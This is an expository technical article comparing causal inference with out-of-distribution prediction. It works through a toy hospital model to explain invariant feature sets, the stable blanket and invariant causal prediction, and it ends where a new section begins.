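# Causal inference and out-of-distribution generalisation: how they differ, and when a causal model is needed

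## Predicting under new conditions and predicting the effects of actions

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a predictive model's ability to stay accurate under conditions that differ from those of its training data. Causal inference is the study of what happens to one quantity when somebody changes another. Both deal with situations for which there are no data, such as a hospital that contributed no records to the training set, or a treatment that its doctors have never given. Since the mid-2010s many researchers have treated the two as nearly the same problem, because it seems natural that knowledge of what causes what would carry over to new conditions.

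Predicting under new conditions and predicting the effects of actions are separate problems, with separate measures of success. A model can forecast well in a new hospital without representing any causes, and a correct estimate of a causal effect can still make a poor forecast. Anyone planning to use a predictive model has to work out which problem they face, and it helps to write both down first.

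### What each problem takes as given

The outcome, $Y$, is the variable to predict or to change. Features are the variables $X$ that a model takes as input. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a year or an experiment, with its own data distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model learned from and the one it is used on. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Translating new UN documents is an ordinary generalisation problem, but translating requests from the public is an out-of-distribution one, because they have looser constructions and different word frequencies.

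Let $f$ be a predictor and $\ell$ a loss, meaning any measure of how far a prediction falls from the truth. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there, and Arjovsky's main target is the worst risk over the whole family $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ of environments that might come up:

$$R^{e}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big], \qquad R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^{e}(f).$$

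Two things are given here. One is data from a few training environments that belong to the family. The other, at the time of use, is the features of each new case, exactly as the world produced them. Only $Y$ is missing, and nobody touches $X$. (Arjovsky concedes that the maximum is a blunt measure. Two predictors that tie in the hardest environment get the same score even if one of them is much worse in an easy one. Averaging over environments would avoid this, but it takes a probability for every environment that might come up, and people seldom have their prior knowledge in that form.)

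In causal inference somebody does touch $X$. The notation $\text{do}(A = a)$, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that an outside agent sets the variable $A$ to the value $a$, as opposed to merely observing that $A$ equals $a$. For a treatment that people either get ($A = 1$) or do not ($A = 0$), Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, write $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the outcomes a person would have in the two cases. The usual target is the average causal effect,

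$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \text{do}(A=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \text{do}(A=0)\big].$$

To predict the effect of an action, we start with the action, a population, and data that may well come from a single environment. For every person, the data lack the outcome with treatment, the outcome without it, or both, because nobody can both receive and not receive the same treatment.

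Their example is a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to enrol, and also more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. So the employment gap between participants and everyone else, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=0]$, mixes the effect of the programme with the effects of education and motivation. If nobody has measured motivation, it is a hidden confounder, meaning an unmeasured common cause of enrolment and employment. Someone forecasting who will be in work next year should use the whole gap, because enrolment is informative about motivation, which helps predict employment. But a ministry deciding whether to enrol everybody needs the effect of the programme alone, so including the part of the gap due to motivation would bias its estimate.

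(An interventional question of this kind is not yet a counterfactual one. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a bet: someone offers you 10,000 dollars for a correct guess at a coin flip, you guess heads, and you lose. Guessing heads rather than tails has no effect on your average winnings. Given that you guessed heads and lost, though, the other guess would have made you 10,000 dollars richer. Counterfactual questions usually need stronger assumptions, often untestable ones, and the decisions at issue here turn on interventional ones.)

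Data alone are not enough to predict under new conditions or to predict the effects of actions. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) gives a short proof for the first problem. If a binary outcome has the conditional distribution $p(y \mid x)$ in the training environment and $q(y \mid x) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$ in a new one, every association is reversed. The better a model learns $p$, the worse it does under $q$, and the only way to avoid this is not to learn at all. For the second problem, Cho notes that Bayes' rule lets one write the same joint distribution of two variables with the arrow running either way. The two versions differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. Both problems therefore require an assumption about how the data arise and which parts of that process can change.

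### Structural causal models and interventions

The usual language for such assumptions is the structural causal model. It consists of one equation for each variable, of the form

$$W_k := f_k(\text{direct causes of } W_k,\; N_k),$$

where the noise terms $N_k$ are independent of one another. Each equation is a mechanism, and the direct causes on its right-hand side are the causal parents of the variable on the left. The sign $:=$ marks the equation as an assignment with a direction. Cho's illustration is a book that someone pushes across a desk: a harder push changes where the book ends up, but moving the book does not change the push. Drawing an arrow from every parent to its child gives the causal graph, which normally contains no loops. "Direct" is always relative to the variables in the model, since adding an intermediate variable can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

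An intervention is an outside change to one or more mechanisms that leaves the others as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and the cooking of the meat equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. With the gas at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to 1 by other means, "flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame, which is equivalent to cutting the arrows that point into the flame in the causal graph. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3 because a change travels only forward along the arrows. A randomised trial is a practical way to do the same thing with people. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health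 insurance no longer influence who takes it.

Fixing a variable at a value is a hard intervention, or do-intervention. Most differences between hospitals or years are less drastic. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) write each variable as a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. A do-intervention sets all of the variable's weights to zero and replaces the noise with a constant. A soft intervention keeps the weights and changes only the noise, by multiplying it by a factor or adding a shift. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines an intervention as a controlled change to the distribution of a variable given its causes. This covers both kinds, with the do-intervention as the extreme case that puts all the probability on a single value.

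Soft interventions formally connect the two problems, because a new environment can be described as an intervention that nobody designed. Peters and colleagues consider environments that differ through unknown and poorly controlled interventions. Their method does not require knowing which variables those interventions target, but it does require that none of them targets $Y$. This condition fails in an example from Cho, because the process that produces the outcome changes. A model that diagnoses COVID-19 from symptoms is trained in the winter of 2021, when the disease was widespread. By the winter of 2024 far fewer people had it, so the model would overestimate the probability of infection.

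*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) notes that some earlier work on worst-case prediction requires every possible test distribution to be an intervention on a structural causal model. It contrasts this with describing the possible changes through those already observed between environments. The causal description has an advantage for comparing prediction with action, though, because the same equations represent both changes in the environment and changes caused by actions.

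### The running model

A model with four variables is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It adapts a toy example by Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*. The environment $E$ sets two numbers, $a$ and $c$, and then

$$
\begin{aligned}
X_1 &:= a + N_1\\
Y &:= X_1 + N_Y\\
X_2 &:= Y + c + N_2\\
X_3 &:= Y + N_3
\end{aligned}
$$

where the four noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

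Think of the environments as hospitals. $X_1$ is a risk factor, and $a$ is how high it runs among the people a given hospital serves. $Y$ is a disease score, higher for worse disease. $X_2$ is a laboratory test for the disease, and $c$ is the calibration error of that hospital's machine, so the same patient would get different readings in different places. $X_3$ is a second test that works the same everywhere. The two tests are anti-causal features, meaning that they are effects of the outcome, as a symptom is of an illness. The risk factor is the only causal parent of $Y$ among the features. (In the example of Pfister and colleagues the risk factor has the same distribution everywhere. The shift $a$ is an addition, so that hospitals can differ in their patients as well as their equipment.)

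The graph has five arrows. They run from the environment $E$ to the risk factor $X_1$ and to the badly calibrated test $X_2$, from $X_1$ to the disease $Y$, and from $Y$ to each of the two tests. No arrow runs from $E$ to $Y$, which matters as much as the five arrows that are present. It means that hospitals differ in whom they treat and in how they measure, but a given level of the risk factor leads to the same distribution of disease in all of them. This is an assumption about the world that anyone applying the graph in practice would have to defend.

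One can read off such a graph which variables carry no further information about each other once certain others are known. The rule has the name d-separation, and the definition here follows *Multivariate Causal Models*, a chapter from the textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf. Take any path between two variables, ignoring which way its arrows point. A set of variables $S$ blocks the path in either of two cases:

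- the path passes through a member of $S$ at which the arrows do not collide, so that the variable is a link in a chain ($\rightarrow \cdot \rightarrow$) or a common cause ($\leftarrow \cdot \rightarrow$);
- the path contains a variable at which two arrows do collide ($\rightarrow \cdot \leftarrow$), and neither that variable nor any of its descendants is in $S$.

If $S$ blocks every path between two variables, it separates them, and they are then independent given $S$ whatever the exact form of the equations. (The reverse can fail when two influences happen to cancel exactly.)

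In the hospital graph, $Y$ separates the risk factor $X_1$ from the reliable test $X_3$. The risk factor affects that test only through the disease, so once a patient's disease score is known, the risk factor adds nothing to a prediction of the reading. It can still help predict $X_2$, because the path from $X_1$ back to $E$ and forward to $X_2$ stays open even when $Y$ is known. If hospitals with high-risk patients happen to own machines that read high, the risk factor will help predict the $X_2$ reading, although it has no influence on the machine. Knowing the hospital $E$ as well closes that path.

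The collision is at $X_2$, where arrows from $E$ and $Y$ meet, since a reading can be high because the patient is ill or because the machine reads too high. While the reading is unknown, this path creates no association between $E$ and $Y$. Once a doctor has seen a high reading, however, learning that this hospital's machine runs high makes severe disease less likely. Conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent, so using a test result as a feature can make a prediction depend on the hospital when it otherwise would not.

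### Autonomy, and why the two problems met

The idea that links causation to prediction under changed conditions is older than machine learning. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo described the autonomy of a relation, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. He measured a relation's autonomy by how wide a class of possible structures it would still hold in. Suppose that someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records the top speed for each position of the throttle. The resulting curve may be very accurate, and good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it stops being true as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold in the altered car, so they have far more autonomy than the throttle curve.

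Haavelmo also distinguished a relation's autonomy, which is how well it would hold under changes that could happen, from its persistence, which is how well it has held under the changes that did happen. A relation may hold for decades only because nothing happened that would break it, so historical data alone cannot show whether it is autonomous. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations took factual knowledge and intuition, and he called this work an art.

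Causal mechanisms are the standard candidates for what stays fixed when conditions change. Kawalec reports Pearl's view that Haavelmo was the first to see that economic models could guide policy. The modern definition of an intervention assumes autonomy, meaning that one equation can be replaced while the others stay the same. For Wang and colleagues, this assumption links observed data to hypothetical actions in a structural model. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, trace the claim that causality helps prediction in new domains to the same assumption. If the mechanism for $Y$ stays fixed while other parts of the system change, the distribution of $Y$ given its causal parents also stays fixed, so a predictor built on those parents should still work in new domains.

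Under favourable conditions the two target quantities even coincide. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) defines the causal predictor, for causal parents $C$, as

$$f_{\text{causal}}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \text{do}(C = c)\big].$$

If the shifts do not change the mechanism for $Y$ and there is no hidden confounder, this equals the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C = c]$, which regression can estimate. If the noise is also additive, the function that answers the causal question also minimises the worst-case squared error over a suitably wide class of such shifts.

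The conditions are demanding, though. Suppose that only some of the parents, $C_s$, are on record and the rest, $U$, are not. What the analyst sees in environment $e$ is an average over the missing ones,

$$P_e(Y \mid C_s) = \int P(Y \mid C_s, u)\, P_e(u \mid C_s)\, du,$$

and the second factor can differ between environments even when the mechanism itself never moves. A regression on true causes may therefore drift from one hospital to the next. Since a complete list of causes is rare in practice, this is probably the normal case rather than the exception.

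The argument so far infers stability from causation, but people who use models often need to reason in other directions, such as asking whether a relation that is stable across environments must be causal. In a section titled "Stable Correlations are Causal Correlations", Cho describes the proposal to count as causal whatever holds in both training and test data, and to dismiss the rest as spurious. Machlanski and colleagues object that the relation between an illness and its symptoms can stay stable across all the environments in a study, in which case discarding the symptoms wastes useful information. The reliable test $X_3$ in the running model illustrates this objection.

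A stable predictor may still be unable to guide action. Haavelmo gave an example from consumer demand. If prices, incomes and the cost of living have all followed regular paths over time, an equation that links consumption to them may fit the record better than the true demand function does, yet be useless for predicting the effect of an arbitrary price change, because it depends on prices continuing to move as they had. Someone who sets a price or treats a risk factor changes the mechanism that used to produce it, and a predictor that has been accurate in every hospital so far may never have been tested on that kind of change.

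## Which features keep a fixed relation to the outcome

The causes of the outcome can be used as features in a forecast that has to stay accurate at a new hospital, and under the right conditions they work. Some other features also work, and the causes are often not the most accurate choice.

### Why the causal parents are stable

The argument for the causal parents needs three assumptions. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, write the mechanism for the outcome in environment $e$ as $Y^e = f(X_{PA}^e, \delta^e)$, where $X_{PA}$ are the causal parents and $\delta$ is the noise. They require that

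- the function $f$ is the same in every environment;
- the noise has the same distribution in every environment;
- within each environment, the noise is independent of the parents.

Now pick out the cases in which the parents take some value $x$. In these cases the outcome is $f(x, \delta)$. By the third assumption, picking them out does not change the distribution of the noise. By the second, that distribution is the same in every environment, and by the first, so is the function that turns it into an outcome. Therefore

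$$P_e(Y \le y \mid X_{PA} = x) = P\big(f(x, \delta) \le y\big),$$

and the environment has dropped out of the right-hand side. The outcome is also $f(x,\delta)$ if an outsider sets the parents to $x$, which is why the causal predictor and the conditional mean coincide under these assumptions.

In the hospital model, one can see the same thing by writing the joint distribution as one factor per mechanism:

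$$p_e(x_1, y, x_2, x_3) = p_e(x_1)\; p(y \mid x_1)\; p_e(x_2 \mid y)\; p(x_3 \mid y).$$

Only the first and third factors carry the subscript $e$. Summing over the two tests and dividing by $p_e(x_1)$ leaves $p(y \mid x_1)$, which is the same in every hospital. Müller, Schmier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms*, stress that only the causal factorisation behaves this way. If we factorise the distribution in another order, a change to a single mechanism usually alters several factors.

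A fixed relation does not guarantee a fixed error. As Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) note in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, the squared error of a predictor built on the parents is constant when the noise is simply added to a function of the parents. Otherwise it can vary with the mix of cases. Suppose that disease scores spread out as the risk factor rises, so that $Y := X_1 + X_1 N_Y$. The best prediction is still $X_1$ in every hospital, but its mean squared error is the average of $X_1^2$, which is $1 + a^2$. Hospitals with high-risk patients would get worse forecasts from a perfectly stable relation. (There is also the plain problem of range. If a new hospital's patients have risk levels that never occurred in training, the relation at those levels may be the same as everywhere else, but nobody has yet seen what it is.)

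### Other sets of features can be stable too

Nothing in the definition of stability mentions causes. A set of features $S$ is an invariant set if the outcome has the same distribution given those features in every environment considered, or in symbols

$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid X_S.$$

If $S$ separates $Y$ from $E$ in the causal graph, then $Y$ is independent of $E$ given $S$. So anyone who has the graph can find invariant sets by checking paths, and this finds all of them unless some effects cancel exactly.

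Two paths lead from the environment to the disease in the hospital graph. The path $E \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow Y$ is a chain that only the risk factor $X_1$ can block, so $X_1$ has to be in the set. The path $E \rightarrow X_2 \leftarrow Y$ has a collider at the badly calibrated test $X_2$, so it stays blocked as long as $X_2$ is left out. The reliable test $X_3$ lies on neither path and is not a descendant of $X_2$, so including it unblocks neither path. So exactly two sets separate $Y$ from $E$: the risk factor alone, and the risk factor with the reliable test.

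The reliable test is a good feature even though intervening on it would not help the patient. Müller and colleagues describe such a feature as a noisy measuring device, whose reading is worth including if the device works identically in all environments, even though the reading is a child of the outcome. For example, a thermometer reading helps predict whether a patient has a fever, although it does not cause the fever.

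It is tempting to conclude that a device that works the same everywhere is a stable feature by itself. It is not, because the meaning of a reading depends on how common the disease is, as in the COVID-19 example. In a hospital with average risk $a$, disease scores have mean $a$ and variance 2, and the test adds noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction from the test alone is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}a + \tfrac{2}{3}X_3,$$

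which depends on the hospital. A predictor trained where $a = 0$ would use $\tfrac{2}{3}X_3$ everywhere, and its mean squared error elsewhere would be $\tfrac{2}{3} + a^2/9$. In the graph, leaving out $X_1$ has left the path $E \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow Y$ open. So stability belongs to sets of features, and asking whether a single feature is stable may have no answer until one knows what else the model will use.

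### The stable blanket

When there are several invariant sets, a forecaster will want the one that predicts best, which Pfister and colleagues call the stable blanket. They assume that all the relevant variables are recorded, that the graph has no loops, and that no environment acts directly on $Y$. Under these assumptions, one can construct the stable blanket in three steps.

1. Find the children of $Y$ that the environment changes directly, meaning those with an arrow from $E$.
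2. Discard these children and all of their descendants.
3. From what remains, keep the parents of $Y$, the children of $Y$, and the other parents of those children.

The first two steps discard features that no invariant set can contain. If $X_2$ is a child of $Y$ that differs between hospitals, it is a collider and the only feature on the path $E \rightarrow X_2 \leftarrow Y$. Including $X_2$ or any of its descendants in the set opens the path, and no other feature on the path can close it. Pfister and colleagues prove that all the remaining features together separate $Y$ from $E$. Adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable squared error, so this largest set is at least as accurate as any other set that separates the two. The third step removes only features that add nothing once the others are known.

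The "other parents" in the third step are easy to overlook because they may be connected to the outcome only through a shared effect. Müller and colleagues give the example of estimating how much petrol a car uses. The money its owner spends on petrol is an effect of consumption and predicts it very well within one country, but fails across countries and years because prices differ. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend using causes as predictors, such as the car model, the local speed limits and the owner's driving habits. But price is another parent of spending, so if it is recorded, we can include both spending and price. Dividing spending by price gives the number of litres in any country, however much the price changes.

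If the environments do not differ, the second step discards nothing, and the stable blanket is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features given which no other feature helps predict $Y$ in a single environment. It consists of the parents of $Y$, its children and the children's other parents. If instead the environment acts on every variable except $Y$, the second step discards all of the children and leaves only the causal parents. Most real problems presumably fall between these extremes, where using only the causes discards useful information.

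Pfister and colleagues proved that the stable blanket has the lowest mean squared error among invariant sets, averaged over the environments. Kühne and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that it holds for each possible intervention, not only on average. Their result also covers every predictor that avoids the discarded features, even if it doesn't use an invariant set.

### What stability costs and what it buys

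In the hospital model, the noise terms are independent with variance 1, so a predictor's mean squared error is the sum of the noise variances in its error plus the square of any constant offset.

With the risk factor alone, the prediction is $X_1$. Since $Y = X_1 + N_Y$, the error is $N_Y$, and the mean squared error is 1 in every hospital.

**The stable pair.** Given the risk factor, the disease score lies around $X_1$ with variance 1, and the reliable test is a second estimate of the score, also with variance 1. Two equally good independent estimates deserve equal weight, so the prediction is $(X_1 + X_3)/2$. Writing $X_1 = Y - N_Y$ and $X_3 = Y + N_3$ gives

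$$Y - \frac{X_1 + X_3}{2} = \frac{N_Y - N_3}{2}, \qquad \text{with mean square } \frac{1 + 1}{4} = 0.5.$$

Neither $a$ nor $c$ appears, so the error is 0.5 everywhere. Adding an effect of the disease halves the error without reducing stability.

**All three features.** In a hospital with a correctly calibrated machine, $c = 0$ and the first test is as good as the second. A model trained there gives each of the three a weight of one third. In a hospital whose machine is off by $c$,

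$$Y - \frac{X_1 + X_2 + X_3}{3} = \frac{N_Y - N_2 - N_3 - c}{3}, \qquad \text{with mean square } \frac{1}{3} + \frac{c^2}{9}.$$

This does better than the stable pair when $\tfrac{1}{3} + c^2/9 < \tfrac{1}{2}$, which means $|c| < \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$. It does worse than even the risk factor alone when $|c| > \sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$.

The stable blanket depends on what the environments can change:

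| What differs between hospitals | Stable blanket | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.33 |
| The risk factor | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 0.33 |
| The risk factor and the first test | $X_1, X_3$ | 0.5 |
| The risk factor and both tests | $X_1$ | 1 |

The second row shows that differences in the risk factor don't require the forecaster to give up any predictive information, because the risk factor is in the set. Only changes to the effects of $Y$ do.

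The stable pair is not always the best choice. If no machine in the country is off by more than 1.2, the predictor with all three features is better in every hospital, although its features are not an invariant set. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) makes the same point with photographs of animals. If every photograph that will ever come up shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background remains informative, and a classifier that uses only the animal discards useful information. If the possible environments include total darkness, even the relation between the animal's appearance in the picture and its species breaks down, and no reasonable solution exists. Which features to use therefore depends on which changes one expects, and that has to be decided separately.

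The training data matter as well. The calculation above assumed that every training hospital had a correctly calibrated machine. Suppose instead that calibration errors average zero across the training hospitals, have variance $V$, and are unrelated to the patients' risk. To ordinary least squares, these errors look like extra noise in the first test, and it weights that test less. The weight on $X_2$ falls from $1/3$ to

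$$\frac{1}{3 + 2V},$$

and the point beyond which the stable pair wins rises from $c^2 = 1.5$ to $c^2 = 1.5 + 2V$. With $V = 4$, for example, a new machine would have to be off by more than 3.08 before dropping the test paid off. Pfister and colleagues prove the general version for linear models: as the differences between training environments grow without limit, the weights on all features outside the stable blanket go to zero. Leaving out unstable features by design therefore pays mostly when the new environment is more extreme than the training ones were.

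### How an effect loses its stability

The stable pair relies on the assumption that the second test works the same everywhere. If some hospital switches to a different reagent and its $X_3$ readings rise by $k$, the error of the pair becomes $(N_Y - N_3 - k)/2$, and its mean square is

$$0.5 + \frac{k^2}{4}.$$

Once $|k|$ exceeds about 1.41, the risk factor alone would have been better. If the first machine is correctly calibrated, the predictor with all three features now beats the "stable" pair whatever the value of $k$. Its error is $\tfrac{1}{3} + k^2/9$, because it puts a third of its weight on the reading that went wrong, while the pair puts half. A forecast that relies on a few trusted features is more fragile if one of them turns out to be unreliable.

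In the graph, the new reagent adds an arrow from $E$ to $X_3$, and the stable blanket shrinks to the risk factor. Recording the change would avoid this, so it is sometimes better to measure what varies than to drop the feature it affects. A hospital that knows $k$ can subtract it, just as the owner of the car can divide by the price of petrol. Similarly, if the first machine's calibration error $c$ were recorded for every hospital, all three features would be usable and the prediction error would be $1/3$ everywhere.

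### When even the causes fail

The causal parents are the safest choice if the three assumptions at the start of this section hold. Each can fail, and so can the assumption that the recorded patients are the ones the model describes.

**Hidden confounders.** Suppose that an unrecorded habit $H$, with mean 0 and variance 1, raises both the risk factor and the disease:

$$X_1 := a + H + N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + H + N_Y.$$

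The mechanism for the disease is still the same in every hospital. But a patient's risk factor now carries information about the habit, and how much a given level implies depends on what is normal locally. The best guess of $H$ is $(X_1 - a)/2$, so the best prediction of the disease from the risk factor is

$$X_1 + \frac{X_1 - a}{2} = 1.5\,X_1 - 0.5\,a,$$

which differs between hospitals. In the graph, the trouble is the path $E \rightarrow X_1 \leftarrow H \rightarrow Y$, which opens as soon as $X_1$ is in the set. Leaving $X_1$ out opens $E \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow Y$ instead. A regression trained where $a = 0$ predicts $1.5\,X_1$, and its mean squared error elsewhere is $1.5 + a^2/4$.

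The true causal effect of the risk factor is 1 per unit, so someone who knew this could use $X_1$ itself as the prediction. The error would then be $H + N_Y$, with mean square 2 in every hospital. That is larger than the regression's error in a typical hospital, but smaller once $|a|$ exceeds about 1.41. The error stays the same across hospitals because of a property that Borriero and colleagues call weak invariance, in which the function and the noise distribution stay fixed but the noise is no longer independent of the parents. Ordinary regression does not find the causal coefficient here, so Borriero and colleagues assume that the analyst also has instrumental variables, which shift the parents without affecting the outcome in any other way.

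If the habit were more common in some hospitals than in others, the relation between the risk factor and $Y$ would differ between hospitals even if the habit had no influence on the risk factor, because the environment would in effect act on $Y$ directly.

Hidden variables are not always a problem, however. If the risk factor acts on the disease through an unmeasured step, such as inflammation, leaving out that step makes the risk factor a direct cause in the reduced graph. Borriero and colleagues prove that the relation between the risk factor and the disease then stays invariant, provided that nothing confounds it and no environment interferes with the hidden step.

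**Selection of the sample.** Suppose the noise is normal and one hospital admits only people with disease scores above 0, while another admits only those with scores above 1. Among recorded patients with a risk factor of 0, the average score is 0.80 at the first hospital and 1.53 at the second, although the disease develops in the same way in both places. If admission depended only on the risk factor, these averages would not differ, because the forecast already conditions on the risk factor.

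A uniform admission rule is not always safe either. If all hospitals admit patients whose reading on the first test exceeds the same cut-off, hospitals whose machines read high will admit milder cases. Admission is then a descendant of $X_2$, and because the data include only admitted patients, they condition on that descendant. This opens the path $E \rightarrow X_2 \leftarrow Y$ even if the forecaster never uses the test.

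**Changes to the outcome's own mechanism.** A new strain of the disease might raise every score by $s$ for a given level of the risk factor. No set of features can separate $Y$ from $E$ when an arrow connects them directly, but the shift adds the most error to predictions based on causes alone. The mean squared error of the risk factor alone becomes $1 + s^2$, while that of the stable pair becomes $0.5 + s^2/4$. Using the reliable test result $X_3$ itself as the prediction gives an error of 1 for any $s$, because the test measures the disease as it now is. So if someone expects the outcome's own mechanism to change, the advice to prefer causes over symptoms should be reversed.

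### Hidden variables and feedback loops

The construction of the stable blanket assumed that every relevant variable is observed and that there are no causal cycles. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) works out what happens without these assumptions.

To deal with hidden variables, one draws a double-headed arrow, $\leftrightarrow$, between two recorded variables that share a hidden cause. Chains of such arrows carry information a long way. Even in a single environment, the Markov blanket grows to include every feature that such a chain connects to $Y$ or to one of its children, along with the parents of all of these. The same chains can also carry the influence of the environment. One of Xiang's examples contains

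$$E \rightarrow X_2 \leftrightarrow X_3 \leftrightarrow X_4 \leftarrow Y.$$

(These eight features come from a different graph and are not the hospital tests.) To keep the chain blocked, a forecaster has to leave out at least one variable at which arrows collide, together with its descendants. Here the forecaster can leave out either $X_2$, which leads to the set $\{X_1, X_3, X_4, X_5, X_8\}$, or $X_4$, which leads to $\{X_1, X_5, X_6, X_7\}$. Xiang calls each of these sets a stable frontier and proves that all stable frontiers are invariant, as long as no environment acts on $Y$ or on a variable connected to $Y$ by a chain of double-headed arrows.

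So with hidden variables, there may be no unique stable blanket. Xiang gives sufficient conditions for uniqueness. The simplest is that no chain of this kind runs from the environment to a child of $Y$. Otherwise, Xiang suggests a rule of thumb, which is to leave out only the collision farthest from $Y$ on each chain because this tends to keep more features. Xiang does not prove that the resulting set predicts best.

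Feedback loops are simpler. Price and supply, for instance, influence each other, so it makes little sense to call either one upstream. Xiang treats all the variables on a loop as one unit and applies the earlier construction to the units. If no environment acts on the loop that contains $Y$, there is again exactly one stable blanket, but it can be much smaller than the Markov blanket. This is because an intervention on one variable in a loop of $Y$'s effects rules out the whole loop and everything downstream of it. In an example with ten features, the Markov blanket has eight members and the stable blanket has three. When there are both hidden variables and loops, stable frontiers still exist under a similar assumption, but there can again be several.

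Finally, Xiang considers loop-free graphs in which the environment does act on a variable that shares a hidden cause with $Y$. An invariant set may still exist, but only if every chain of double-headed arrows from the environment to $Y$ contains a collision from which no directed path leads to $Y$. If any chain lacks such a collision, no set of features separates $Y$ from the environment, however many features are available.

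The example with the hidden habit has a graph of this kind. Its chain is $E \rightarrow X_1 \leftrightarrow Y$, and the only collision is at the risk factor, which causes the disease. If the risk factor were correlated with the disease only because of the habit, the forecaster could drop it and rely on the second test alone. Because the risk factor does cause the disease, the forecast is unstable whether or not it includes the risk factor.

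## Finding stable predictors in data from several environments

Constructing the stable blanket requires a causal graph, which most forecasters do not have. But they may have patient records with a column for the hospital, and if the hospitals differ, this column can make up for part of the missing knowledge. Several procedures use it to search for invariant sets. Some output a list of likely causes and others output a predictor, and it is a mistake to use the list for prediction or the predictor to identify causes.

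### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues propose the following procedure, which they call invariant causal prediction:

1. Take every subset of the features, including the empty set, and test the hypothesis that the outcome has the same distribution given that subset in every environment.
2. Accept the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Return the features that all the accepted sets have in common.

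For linear models, a subset of predictors can be tested in two ways. The first test predicts the outcomes in each environment from a regression fitted to all the others, and rejects the subset if the errors are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals (actual minus predicted outcomes) across environments.

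The reason for taking the intersection is short enough to give in full. Let $S^*$ be the causal parents of the outcome, and suppose that they are an invariant set, as they are if the mechanism for $Y$ stays fixed and nothing hidden confounds it. A valid test then rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Whenever it does not, $S^*$ is one of the accepted sets, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside $S^*$. Hence

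$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(S^* \text{ accepted}) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha.$$

Twenty features have more than a million subsets, but the guarantee depends on the test of only one subset, so no correction for multiple testing is needed. Wrongly accepting an unstable set cannot add features to the intersection of the accepted sets.

The split into environments must not depend on the outcome or on any of its effects. Splitting patients by year of admission is fine, but splitting them by a test result would condition on an effect of the disease and could make the true causes look unstable.

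One example with real data uses 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lack one gene. The activity of a certain gene varies more in the altered strains than in the ordinary ones, which rules out the empty set. No significant difference remains given the activity of a second gene, so the set containing only that gene passes. The procedure therefore names the second gene as a cause unless some other set without it also passes, in which case it names nothing.

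In simulations with 100 kinds of linear model, the procedure wrongly identified a variable as a cause in at most about 5% of data sets, as designed, while every competing method had error rates of 40% or more in some settings. This error control makes the procedure cautious, and it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal noise.

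In the hospital model there are eight subsets to test. With unlimited data, and barring exact cancellations, the results depend on what varied among the training hospitals:

| What varies in training | Accepted sets | Features in all of them | Most accurate accepted set | Its mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight | None | $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$ | 0.33 |
| Risk $a$ | The four that contain $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $\{X_1, X_2, X_3\}$ | 0.33 |
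| Calibration $c$ | $\emptyset$, $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_3\}$, $\{X_1, X_3\}$ | None | $\{X_1, X_3\}$ | 0.5 |
| Both | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1, X_3\}$ | $X_1$ | $\{X_1, X_3\}$ | 0.5 |

The risk factor has to vary across environments to be identified as a cause. If only the calibration varies, the bad test can be detected but no causes can be identified, because the disease is equally common everywhere and the empty set of predictors counts as stable. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal noise, a second environment that disturbs every feature at once is enough to identify all the parents. For some graphs, a shift in a single well-placed parent is also enough.

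Even when the procedure identifies a cause, it may not determine the size of the effect, because its confidence interval for a coefficient is the union of the intervals from all accepted sets. In the bottom row of the table, the coefficient of the risk factor is 1 in the regression on $X_1$ alone and 0.5 in the regression on the pair. The true effect is 1, but the procedure cannot determine which value is right, however many patients the hospitals contribute.

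### Why the answer is often empty

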